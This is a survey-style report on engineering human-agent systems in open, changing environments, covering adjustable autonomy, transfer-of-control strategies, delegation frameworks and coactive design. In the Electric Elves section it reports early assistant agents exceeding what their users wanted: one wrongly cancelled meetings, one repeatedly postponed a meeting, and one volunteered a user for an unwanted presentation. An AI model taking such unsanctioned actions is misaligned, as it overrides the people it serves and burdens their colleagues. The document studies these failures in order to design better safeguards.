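# Engineering systems of people and software agents in open, changing environments: design principles and open problems

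## What human-agent systems are and what makes a setting open

A human-agent system is one in which people and autonomous software work on the same task, or on connected tasks, so that the result depends on both. These systems range from one person with an assistant program that manages a calendar to a rescue operation in which hundreds of responders, volunteers and drones divide up a disaster area. People may take part as supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. Their role affects what they are responsible for and what they can observe.

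The design problem is hardest where nobody controls the whole system, participants arrive and leave during the work, and the situation keeps changing. Most software engineering methods were developed in more orderly settings, where one organisation commissions, specifies, tests and maintains a program.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions without step-by-step instruction. Computer scientists have never fully agreed on what the word means, and some count people as agents too. It is clearer to use *agent* only for software and *participant* for any person or agent that acts in the system.

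Most agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the *principal*. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025) describes agents as active computational entities that represent principals. An agent can do its job perfectly and still obstruct everyone else if its principal wants something the others do not.

A *role* is a set of tasks, permissions and duties that a participant can take on or give up. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, 1999) presents an early design method built around roles. It describes each role by its responsibilities, its permissions and the protocols through which it deals with other roles. One example is an office "coffee filler". The holder may read whether the machine is full or empty, must refill it when it runs out and tell the workers when fresh coffee is ready, and must never let the stock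 of coffee fall to zero. The description doesn't depend on who holds the role, so the duties remain when the holder changes, which makes roles useful where membership changes. A company, for example, has many presidents over its lifetime. One person can also hold several roles, as when someone in a small firm both makes the tea and fetches the post.

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, organisations and software whose joint behaviour produces the result. Singh (2015), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, calls it "a microsociety in which autonomous parties interact with and about technical objects". A designer who accepts this must treat people as part of the system, not as users outside it. The Software Engineering Institute took the same position in *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* (2006), a study for the US Army. If many people attempt the same action at once,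 they change the demands on the software, which needs procedures for adapting.

In an *open system*, different parties build and own the participants, which may enter and leave without telling the others. In a closed system, the designer knows the number and nature of the agents beforehand. Most research has dealt with closed systems. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a constant number of agents that start at the same time. Openness is a matter of degree. *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) ties it to how much of the existing system has to change when a component joins or leaves. For example, a server that sends personalised information to its clients is not perfectly open, because it must add each new client to the right distribution lists.

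### Human-agent collectives and the disaster scenario

In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) gave that name to open systems in which people and agents form short-lived teams and either may take the lead. Sometimes a person directs and the agents advise. In other cases, such as automatic parking, the agent has control and the person supports it. These roles can also reverse during a task, because the person gets a more urgent request or the agent meets something it cannot handle. Earlier work mostly fixed in advance who had authority, and it assumed that participants were well-meaning.

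Their worked example is the aftermath of a major natural disaster. First responders, humanitarian organisations, reporters and local people are all in the area, and many need to decide where to concentrate in the coming days. Some organisations have brought drones. Some locals have set up their own sensors, as residents did after the Fukushima accident in Japan, where more than 500 of their Geiger counters were running within two weeks. Others post requests for help on public crisis maps. There is plenty of information, but its reliability varies, and a reading from a home-built sensor may deserve less confidence than a report from an international aid agency.

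At the start of the day, participants register when they are available, what they can bring (a drone, a truck, medical supplies) and which tasks they would like to do, such as searching the area near the school or finding out whether a district has running water. A person or an agent then proposes a plan that groups people, agents and equipment into teams. Several plans may compete, and some are never carried out. The responders who join can accept the plan or amend it. One adds waypoints to a route to gather more information on the way. Another objects that the plan leaves out a subtask that matters more than the ones it includes. The agents recompute the plan to account for these changes, and the exchange continues until the participants agree.

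The plan seldom runs smoothly, because more urgent tasks turn up, planned ones prove unnecessary, responders tire and drones run out of power. Teams then disband, and new ones form with a different mix of abilities. A group of drones may be told to photograph an area without disturbing anyone until it has finished. If one drone has trouble manoeuvring in a tight space or finds something important, it has to decide whether to interrupt a responder or ask an online crowd to look at the images. As the operation grows to hundreds of participants, the coordinators leave more of the planning to the agents and intervene when the agents judge badly, for instance about how tired people are.

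After some days, the local volunteers become less willing to help, and those who remain work only in their own neighbourhoods, so other areas have too few volunteers. The organisers might then offer rewards for recruiting friends and family, or extra credit for urgent work further from home.

Jennings and colleagues draw four research challenges from systems of this sort:

- *Flexible autonomy*: an agent sometimes acts without any reference to people and at other times works under close guidance. Designers have to settle when each is right.
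- *Agile teaming*: people and agents come together for a joint goal and disband afterwards. The team-forming algorithms of the time handled tens of participants, not hundreds, and typically assumed complete knowledge of what everyone wanted and could do.
- *Incentive engineering*: designers choose rewards that lead self-interested participants towards results that are good for the whole, because nobody in an open system can simply give orders to everyone else.
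- *Accountable information infrastructure*: people can check and audit decisions that mix human judgement, agents' choices and sensor data. This requires provenance, a record of each result's sources, authors and methods.

The article by Jennings and colleagues presents a research programme, and the disaster operation it describes is imagined. They wrote that researchers would have to build prototypes and try them in realistic settings to learn how people respond to working in such teams.

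### Three separate difficulties

The rescue operation is difficult because its membership is open, conditions change, and the participants' owners want different things. Writers often group these difficulties under the word "openness". *PLATO* (2026), for example, follows an earlier survey in distinguishing agent openness (agents join or leave), task openness (tasks appear or vanish) and frame openness (the agents' own goals, preferences or capabilities change). That scheme leaves out ownership, which is arguably what separates a rescue by twenty organisations from an exercise by one army unit with its own drones.

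When membership is open, the designer can no longer assume that all the parts are known. *Toward Open-World Software* (Baresi, Di Nitto and Ghezzi, 2006) describes conventional software as closed because its components do not change while it runs. Engineers can therefore test the components together before release. They cannot do this in the rescue operation, because no designer knew about the volunteer who registers a truck at noon, and a team may learn that a drone has gone only when it fails to report. Engineers can still decide beforehand how a newcomer announces itself, what it may do, and how the others find out that it has left. One partial remedy the paper points to is publish/subscribe software, in which a dispatcher forwards each message to the components that have asked for messages of that type. A newcomer can then start work at once, without anyone reconfiguring the rest.

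Changing conditions would be a problem even if the participants were well known and stayed the same, because requirements don't stay fixed long enough to build for them. Developers ordinarily handle change by collecting requests, revising the design, verifying the new version and redeploying it. Baresi and colleagues observe that this routine works when the outside world changes slowly. But a rescue plan may be out of date within the hour. *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* goes further and argues that some requirements never settle, because each attempt at a solution changes the problem. It compares ultra-large-scale systems to cities, which continue to function while construction and repair go on every day.

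When the parts of a system have owners with different aims, engineers cannot assume that anyone has final authority over the whole. Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, argue that software engineering methods presuppose an owner who can make design decisions and enforce them. They contrast this with a "coalition of systems", whose members work together, sometimes reluctantly, because it is in their interest. Their example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Investigators traced the trigger to a single urgent sale of futures contracts worth $4.1 billion, whose effects spread through the trading programs of many firms. Software bugs did not cause the crash. The programs belonged to organisations with different purposes, and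 none of their owners or developers had foreseen what the programs would do in combination.

Early design methods for agents avoided this difficulty. Wooldridge and colleagues stated that their method suited systems of fewer than 100 agents and was not for systems that allow true conflict. Two years later, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications*, Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues (2001) concluded that Gaia, the developed form of that method, would need changes to be suitable for the Internet. Designers of Internet systems cannot assume that agents previously unknown to the system will cooperate.

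These difficulties call for different remedies. A fire service's own fleet of drones has open membership, since drones drop out and replacements arrive. The service has to detect missing drones and replan, but it needs no bargaining or rewards because it owns the whole fleet. A ten-year contract between three rival firms has fixed membership but conflicting aims, which faster replanning will not reconcile.

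### What language-model agents changed

Before large language models (programs trained on text that can follow written instructions), agents mostly coordinated through message formats set by their designers, which *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) calls a "historical reliance on rigid communication scaffolding". *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes how an agent built on a language model can take a loosely worded task, break it into steps and coordinate with others in ordinary language. Such an agent can also use general tools such as email, a calendar or a web browser. In the disaster scenario, a coordinator could now write "find out which districts have water" and leave the agent to work out whom to ask.

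Loosely worded requests are convenient, but they seldom state the limits of the agent's authority. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant asked to organise a user's busy week. It may be acceptable for the assistant to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and an assistant that asks about everything is of little use. Sometimes the agent has to find out what it is permitted to do while carrying out the task. *Work Agents* (2026) cites a test in which a bank's agent is asked to unlock a card. The agent has to retrieve the relevant policy and check the card's status to learn that a security hold forbids the unlocking and that it must offer to refer the case to the security team.

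Language-model agents also meet agents that other people have configured to serve other principals. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a professor's agent could arrange meetings with the agents of up to seven students or teaching assistants. All the agents were honest, and the group's membership did not change. A single agent with access to all the calendars could have solved each case. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and kept a separate context for each conversation, every attempt at a group meeting with three or more teaching assistants failed. The agents either kept exchanging messages without agreeing on a time or left different assistants with different times. Giving each agent a single context for all its conversations raised success with seven assistants from zero to nine of ten runs. So a good part of the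 failure came from the software around the model, and a more capable model would not necessarily have fixed it.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding, appropriate delegation or aligned incentives. They also say that language models have reduced the work of giving an agent structured knowledge about its domain, which had long been a bottleneck. Together, these points suggest that it has become much easier to add an agent to an open system but not much easier to make the system work.

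### Rival views and disputed questions

Researchers disagree about how to build for such settings. Some hold that control should pass between people and agents as conditions change, so that the drones work alone until they need a responder's judgement. Others would design agents as team members that can keep track of their partners and help them. Others would have designers specify only the interaction, meaning what each participant owes the others, and leave each participant's inner workings to its owner. Another approach, borrowed from economics, is to allocate the work through incentives. Researchers also disagree about who should be in charge, with some arguing that people should stay in command and others that capable agents should organise themselves.

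These views depend on different answers to factual questions, some of which researchers have begun to test. When does adding a person or another agent improve the result? Can people supervise agents that are faster and more numerous than they are? How can participants decide whom to trust when anyone may join? If each participant behaves well, will the system as a whole behave well? When many participants produce an outcome together, who is responsible for it, and can the record show who that is?

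## The view that control should pass between people and agents as conditions change

The simplest way to divide work between people and machines is to decide once, before the work starts, who does what. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer using the list assigns each task to whichever is better at it.

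Some of the entries are out of date, since software now perceives patterns and recalls facts very well. But a corrected list would still compare people and machines only in general, without accounting for who is available at the time. During a rescue, for example, the responder best at judging a drone's photograph may be driving or out of radio contact when it arrives.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer scheme with ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The designer chooses a level separately for gathering information, analysing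 it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A drone might photograph a district without supervision (a high level for gathering) but only recommend which street to evacuate (level 4 for selecting).

They advised designers to choose levels by considering first the effects on the person, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They accepted that the level could change during operation, but their scheme only lays out the options and gives no rule for switching between them. Researchers on *adjustable autonomy* look for such a rule. The term means changing, during the work, which decisions an agent takes alone and which it passes to a person.

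### When to act, ask or wait

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, to derive a rule for when an agent should act. His test system, LookOut, worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

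Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if not. Suppose that acting is worth 10 if the action is wanted and -30 if it is not. Asking is worth 7 if the action is wanted, because the question takes a little time, and -1 if it is not. Waiting is worth 0 either way. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

- acting: 10*p* - 30(1 - *p*) = 40*p* - 30
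- asking: 7*p* - (1 - *p*) = 8*p* - 1
- waiting: 0

Asking is better than waiting when 8*p* - 1 is above 0, so when *p* is above 0.125. Acting is better than asking when 40*p* - 30 exceeds 8*p* - 1, so when *p* is above about 0.906. The agent should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.125, ask when it is between 0.125 and about 0.906, and act when it is higher. An agent that is 85 per cent sure should still ask, because a wrong action does much more harm than a question.

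The thresholds move when the question becomes more expensive, for instance because the user is concentrating on something else:

| Extra cost of a question | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.906 | above 0.906 |
| 4 | below 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.781 | above 0.781 |
| 8 | below 0.75 | never | above 0.75 |

Once the extra penalty for asking reaches 5, asking is not the best choice at any level of confidence. The agent then chooses between acting and waiting, which are equally good when it is 75 per cent sure. This is awkward in the rescue, because an agent that is 80 per cent sure asks a responder who is resting but acts without asking one who is busy, although it knows no more in the second case.

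The other values also change in practice. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the agent fails to help. The agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by doing less. When LookOut could not find a definite date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

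Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut waited longer before making an offer when the message was longer, because people preferred to finish reading first. If the user did not answer a question, it apologised and disappeared.

Giving up is harmless when it only leaves a calendar entry unfilled, but it can cause problems when other people are waiting for the answer.

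### Strategies for passing control back and forth

This problem arose in Electric Elves, a system of assistant agents at the University of Southern California. Each researcher in one group had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give presentations and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong with the first version and what replaced it.

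The first Fridays learned from examples. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should take such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees (sets of branching if-then rules), one for choosing an action and one for choosing who decides. When the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited for an answer indefinitely, while the other people in the meeting room waited too. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. That led to failures of its own:

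- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired and forced it to choose.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

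Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover of control, whether to the user or the agent, was too rigid. They proposed *transfer-of-control strategies*, or planned sequences of steps. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human user, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements with the rest of the team, usually by postponing something. H(5)A means the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, and decides alone if no answer comes. HDHA means the agent asks the user, delays the meeting to give the user more time, keeps waiting, and decides alone if there is still no answer.

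Four quantities determine how good a strategy is: the quality of each party's decision, the probability that a party answers by a given time, the cost to the team of waiting, and the cost of a delay. For the strategy "ask until time T, then decide", the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H - W(t)] dt + (1 - F(T)) [Q_A - W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of the user answering at time t, and F(T) is the probability that the user has answered by T. Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first term covers cases where the user answers by T, and the second covers the rest.

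The agent should therefore take control back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. This may never happen. If the harm rises at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same, the case for waiting doesn't change, so an agent that was right to ask is right to keep waiting. A delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and an unreachable user won't use it.

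For the model, the researchers estimated from their own group that users took an average of five minutes to answer a message at their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part, with the user in the office, the agent deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting without limit scored -277, and asking first and then deciding scored 41.9. For a large meeting at which the user would only listen, with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than deciding alone, and adding a delay reduced the score to 7.7. No strategy did well in every situation, which is the strongest argument against fixing the division of work in advance.

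To choose a strategy during the day, the new Fridays used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. It distinguished 2,800 possible states for each meeting and found the best action in each. A wrong cancellation carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. Each further postponement carried a larger penalty than the last, and the program ruled out a fourth postponement, so Friday chose one long delay over many short ones. Users could add rules that overrode the calculation, and some forbade their agent to move any meeting to lunchtime.

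Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most users the agents made at least half of the delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four kinds of failure. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. People adjusted to the system in unplanned ways. Some arrived a minute or two early so that their agent would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

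This is good evidence that the method can run for months in a working office, but weaker evidence that changing control was what helped. The users were members of the research group, including the designers, and the comparison was with an earlier version that made decisions in an entirely different way. One result also suggests that flexible control is worth its complexity only where conditions vary from one decision to the next. Choosing a presenter followed much the same pattern each time, so the researchers could replace the planner for that decision with three lines of code that always used one strategy. In a check against logs from three past cases, the two programs made the choice at nearly the same time.

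### A planner whose orders people may refuse

Conditions in a disaster vary a great deal, and the people receiving tasks have their own reasons for declining them. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, by Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, describes HAC-ER, which uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to turn large numbers of public reports into a picture of the situation. People and agents then use that picture to direct several drones and plan the work of responders on the ground. Another part of the system tracks the provenance of the information. Emergency experts and volunteers helped design HAC-ER through workshops, laboratory studies and field trials of successive prototypes.

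AtomicOrchid is a game for studying how well the planning of ground work succeeds with real people. In *AtomicOrchid*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2014) point out that algorithms for assigning rescue tasks had done well in simulations with software responders, but that nobody had used them to guide human responders in real time. In the game, a satellite with radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb. Players with mobile phones move around a real outdoor area for up to 30 minutes and carry people and supplies to safety before a radioactive cloud reaches them. The design includes physical effort and time pressure because simulations leave both out.

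Each player is a medic, a firefighter, a soldier or a transporter, and every rescue needs a particular pair. A victim needs a medic and a firefighter, an animal needs a medic and a transporter, and fuel needs a soldier and a firefighter. A human coordinator and a planning agent work at headquarters, and only they can see the whole cloud. Each player's phone shows the local radiation reading, the player's health, and the positions of the other players and the targets.

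The planner uses the players' positions and the radiation readings to work out who should go where, and with whom. Its Markov decision process covers the whole team and accounts for the cloud spreading unpredictably and for the possibility that a player will arrive late or turn down the task. The planner then tells each player, in a short message, which target to pick up, where, and with which teammate.

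A player can accept or reject the instruction. If a medic rejects a task because she is exhausted, the planner records the refusal as a constraint and computes a new plan that respects it. Players can therefore veto their own tasks while the planner still coordinates the team. However, the planner records only the refusal, not the reason for it. The reason matters because each constraint leaves the planner with fewer pairs to choose from, and a permanent constraint suits an injury better than a passing reason, such as a wish to finish another rescue first. The human coordinator is useful here mainly for finding out what a refusal means, by messaging the medic to ask about her health and what she intends to do instead.

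Ramchurn, Huynh and their co-authors tested each part of HAC-ER separately, against standard methods that did not combine people and agents in this way. Such tests can show whether a part is worth having, but they don't isolate the effect of letting control move during the work. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the existing AtomicOrchid with two other versions, one in which the same planner gives orders that nobody can refuse and one in which it only advises the coordinator.

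### How the task should change the authority granted

Agents based on language models have made the question more pressing, because they can take on loosely described work and pass parts of it to other agents. In Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for this situation, without experiments. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, and argue that the transfer should depend on the task and change as the work goes on. Of the many task characteristics they list, three most affect how far an agent should act alone, and Horvitz's rule makes their effects easy to calculate.

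*Reversibility* is the degree to which the effects can be undone. For example, an agent can redraft an unsent email but cannot recall one that a stranger has read. In the worked example, if undoing an unwanted action reduces the loss from 30 to 2, the agent should act whenever *p* is above 0.25, rather than 0.906. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects can be reversed. If the effects are irreversible and the stakes are high, the work should stop at once or go to a person.

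*Criticality* is the severity of the consequences of failure. Suppose the stakes are ten times higher, so that acting is worth 100 if the action is wanted and -300 if not, while the penalty for asking stays the same. Asking is now worth 97 if the action is wanted and -1 if not, so the agent should ask in almost every case, whenever *p* lies between about 0.01 and 0.99. Under the proposal, an agent's permissions depend on criticality. For routine tasks that are easily reversed, an agent can hold standing permission. In hospitals or on a power grid, it would receive access only when a task requires it and only while the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate.

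*Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. Computer code is easy to check because a program can test it, while open-ended research needs experts to assess it. Under the framework, a task should be delegated only if its outcome can be checked precisely. If a task is too vague or takes too many resources to check, the delegator should break it into pieces that can be checked. A check reduces the loss from a bad decision only if it happens before the decision takes effect, or if the effect can be undone. For example, photographs taken the next morning can show that a team evacuated the wrong street, but they can only improve later evacuations. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest when a task can be both checked and reversed.

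In the disaster scenario, an agent could redraw search routes freely, because a coordinator can compare them with a map and discard them. It could send a drone to a new district under standing permission, within battery and airspace limits. It should ask before diverting the only ambulance, because the lost minutes cannot be recovered. If the agent passes part of a task to another agent, Tomašev and colleagues propose that it hand over only the permissions required for that part. They also propose that the system automatically withdraw an agent's permissions when it begins to behave suspiciously.

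They add that short, predictable tasks of little consequence may not justify all this assessment, and the delegator should simply do them. They also note that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them without looking, so the decision to ask a question should account for its effect on the attention people give to later ones.

Other proposals from 2026 extend the idea. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, replaces the choice between acting and asking with a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent only recommends, at 1 it acts without review, and in between the system blends the agent's action with a default. A neural network would learn to lower the setting as risk rises. Cámara (2026), in *Rethinking Software Development as a Self-Adaptive Socio-Technical System*, applies changing control to teams of programmers and agents. In his model, it can be worthwhile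 to have a person walk through a change that the agents have already completed and tested, because otherwise the team gradually stops understanding its own software. The act-ask-wait rule doesn't include this benefit, because it is based only on the value of a person's answer to the present question.

### Where the probabilities and costs come from

This view's weakness is that its rule depends on numbers that are seldom available in open settings. The agent must estimate how likely it is to be right, how likely a person is to answer, how good the answer will be, and how much errors and delays will harm everyone else. Electric Elves' designers could estimate these things because they worked with the same few people every day. Even so, they assumed that any answer a user gave was correct.

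Deciding when to transfer control is harder when participants come and go. Rovatsos (2014), in *Multiagent Systems for Social Computation*, observes that designers of systems with many human participants usually do not know at the outset under what conditions people can or will perform a task. Often no other participant can verify the result, for example when the work is done at a distant site or consists of giving an opinion. An agent that never finds out whether a decision was right cannot improve its estimates from experience. A volunteer who registered a truck an hour ago has no record of response times, and may belong to an organisation that weighs delay differently.

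The recent proposals have not removed the difficulty. Sun takes the definition of a safe decision as given and leaves experiments for later. Cámara states that all the probabilities and costs in his demonstration are synthetic. His results show that the best arrangement of people and agents can change with the situation, but not how often it does in real projects. In some of his cases, where saving resources mattered most, a fixed arrangement with autonomous agents was good enough.

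The effect of a bad estimate of *p* depends on the direction of the error and the penalty for asking. Suppose the agent in the worked example believes *p* is 0.95 when it is really 0.6. It acts, for an expected value of -6, when asking would have been worth 3.8. If it believed *p* was 0.25, its error would be just as large, but it would ask, which is the right choice. When the penalty for asking is small, the range of *p* in which the agent should ask is so wide that a rough estimate will usually do, provided the agent is not overconfident. When the penalty is large, the range shrinks to 0.625-0.781, and a modest error in either direction leads to the wrong choice. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the costs in their planner. Small changes around the values they used made little difference, but elsewhere a small change altered the agent's behaviour sharply.

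Designers can avoid some of the estimation. As Horvitz points out, a system doesn't have to calculate expected values if people set the thresholds directly. Users of Electric Elves could also forbid particular actions. A rule such as "never divert an ambulance without asking" needs no probabilities, but someone must know the work well enough to write it and have the authority to impose it on every agent involved. In a rescue by twenty organisations, each can write such rules only for its own agents.

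## The view that agents should be designed as members of a team

Rules for passing control determine who makes each decision, but not how a person and an agent do work together that neither can finish alone, or what each has to tell the other along the way. Another group of researchers, many of whom had studied aviation and military command, started with these questions. They looked at what people do when they work well together and asked how much of it software could do.

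### What joint work requires

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, argue that joint work has four requirements.

The participants need an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, which the article calls the *Basic Compact*. Each party agrees to put its short-term goals aside at times, to repair misunderstandings when it notices them, and to signal before it drops out. The parties don't need identical goals. Drivers on a motorway keep to a compact although each mainly wants a safe journey. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn the others to expect something unusual.

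Team members must also be *mutually predictable*, because nobody can plan around a partner whose next action they can't anticipate. Skilled teams become predictable through long experience together. Organisations with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures instead, and an open system would have to do the same, since its participants seldom have time to get to know each other.

Team members must be *mutually directable*, meaning that each can change what the others are doing when priorities change. They also need *common ground*, the relevant shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages. Common ground deteriorates unless someone maintains it. For example, during one army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether a particular officer had noticed it, so he rang the officer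 to check.

Automation often fails at this kind of upkeep. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot may compensate without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then takes over late and unprepared. An alarm at a fixed threshold is of limited help because it usually goes off too early or too late. In the rescue, a drone that needs nearly full power to hold its position in the wind should report this before it has to land, but not at every gust.

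The requirements can also conflict. An agent that adapts to its user becomes harder for the user to predict. Every signal takes time and attention, so Klein and colleagues say that team members also have a duty to limit the effort spent on coordination.

### The case against levels of autonomy

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, object to designing by levels of autonomy because the word "autonomy" covers both *self-sufficiency*, the ability to do a task without help, and *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. People trust a machine too much if it has more freedom than ability, and underuse it if it has more ability than freedom. NASA's early Mars rovers were underused because a large team of engineers managed their every move for fear of an expensive failure. Even a machine with plenty of ability and freedom can be a bad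 partner if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

A mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and people and machines may divide each one differently. A single scale of autonomy levels hides these differences. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher" on the scale. Their article cites a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Department of Defense to stop debating how to define the levels.

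Some of this criticism applies only to crude uses of the idea. The scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already had a separate, changeable level for each function, and the Board itself wrote that people often misread Sheridan's original scale. But even the finer scheme is open to the objection that a level, however carefully chosen, divides the work without specifying how the parties will support each other while they do it.

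Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. The people around it have new work to do, such as setting its goals and checking its progress. Users of Electric Elves, for example, began arriving early for meetings.

Rules for passing control are still useful for decisions that one party can make alone, such as moving a meeting, where the choice is between acting, asking and waiting. The team view is more useful when both parties work on the same thing at the same time.

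### Coactive design, applied to a drone search

"Be a good team member" is not something a programmer can implement. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a procedure for turning it into requirements. They distinguish *hard* dependencies, without which the work cannot go on, from *soft* ones, which only make it go better. A robot that can lift 50 pounds has a hard dependency when the box weighs 60. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is serving a soft one. The procedure has five steps:

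1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each requires.
2. List the possible arrangements. In each, one participant performs the subtask and the others support.
3. Rate the performer as reliable, not fully reliable, partly able or unable. Rate each supporter as unable to help, able to improve efficiency, able to improve reliability, or indispensable.
4. Choose which kinds of support to build in. For each, work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
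5. Choose mechanisms that meet those requirements, then check whether they have disturbed any of the other relationships. If they have, return to the table.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named observability and directability as the properties to design in from the beginning. Johnson and colleagues later added predictability and a way to derive all three properties from the task.

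Suppose a drone has to search the streets around the school for stranded people, and a responder with a phone is nearby. A designer might fill in the table like this:

| Subtask | Drone | Responder's help | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid walls and cables | Reliable | None, because the radio link is too slow | Flight software that needs no help |
| Decide which streets to search first | Reliable | Improves efficiency, because she knows where residents gather | A view of the route before take-off, and a way to reorder it |
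| Recognise a person in an image | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | The image and its location, a known rule for when the drone will ask, and an answer that changes its flight |
| Judge whether the person needs help | Partly able | Indispensable | Live video, the remaining battery time, and a way to move the drone closer |
| Reach the person | Unable | She performs it and the drone supports her | Her position, so that the drone can warn her of blocked streets |

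The row on recognising a person shows how the requirements follow from the ratings. The responder can't judge an image she can't see, so the image must be observable. Her answer is useful only if it changes what the drone does, so the drone must be directable. The drone must also be predictable, because unless she knows it will stop and ask when it is unsure, she will feel obliged to watch the video all the time. Johnson and colleagues derive the same three requirements for an earlier robot, which sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through.

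In an open system, the ratings also indicate what happens if the responder leaves. The drone still avoids walls, though it searches in a worse order and makes more mistakes about what it sees. It cannot judge who needs help, so the organisers should arrange a replacement for that subtask first.

The method assumes that the designer knows what the participants can do. A column may stand for a role, so it is enough to specify "any trained responder." But the designer can't rate a volunteer whose skills nobody knows.

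Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. Twenty-six teams qualified, and Johnson's won with 52 points out of 60, ahead of the runner-up's 39. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first automated the grasping and lifting with a fixed script. It kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the script no longer gave the operator a chance to check. The final version showed the operator each step in advance and allowed them to change, repeat or skip it. The team used 50 scripts over five runs and recovered from the eight that failed.

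The final score also reflects the robot's walking software and the operator's skill, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same devices without their method. The result is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the operator involved than for using the table.

### The synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona tested a program that served as a full member of a human team. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) used a simulated drone with a crew of three, who communicated by typed messages. The navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits for each target, and the pilot flies the drone. The photographer agrees an altitude and speed with the pilot, takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough. The team can miss the photograph if a message arrives late.

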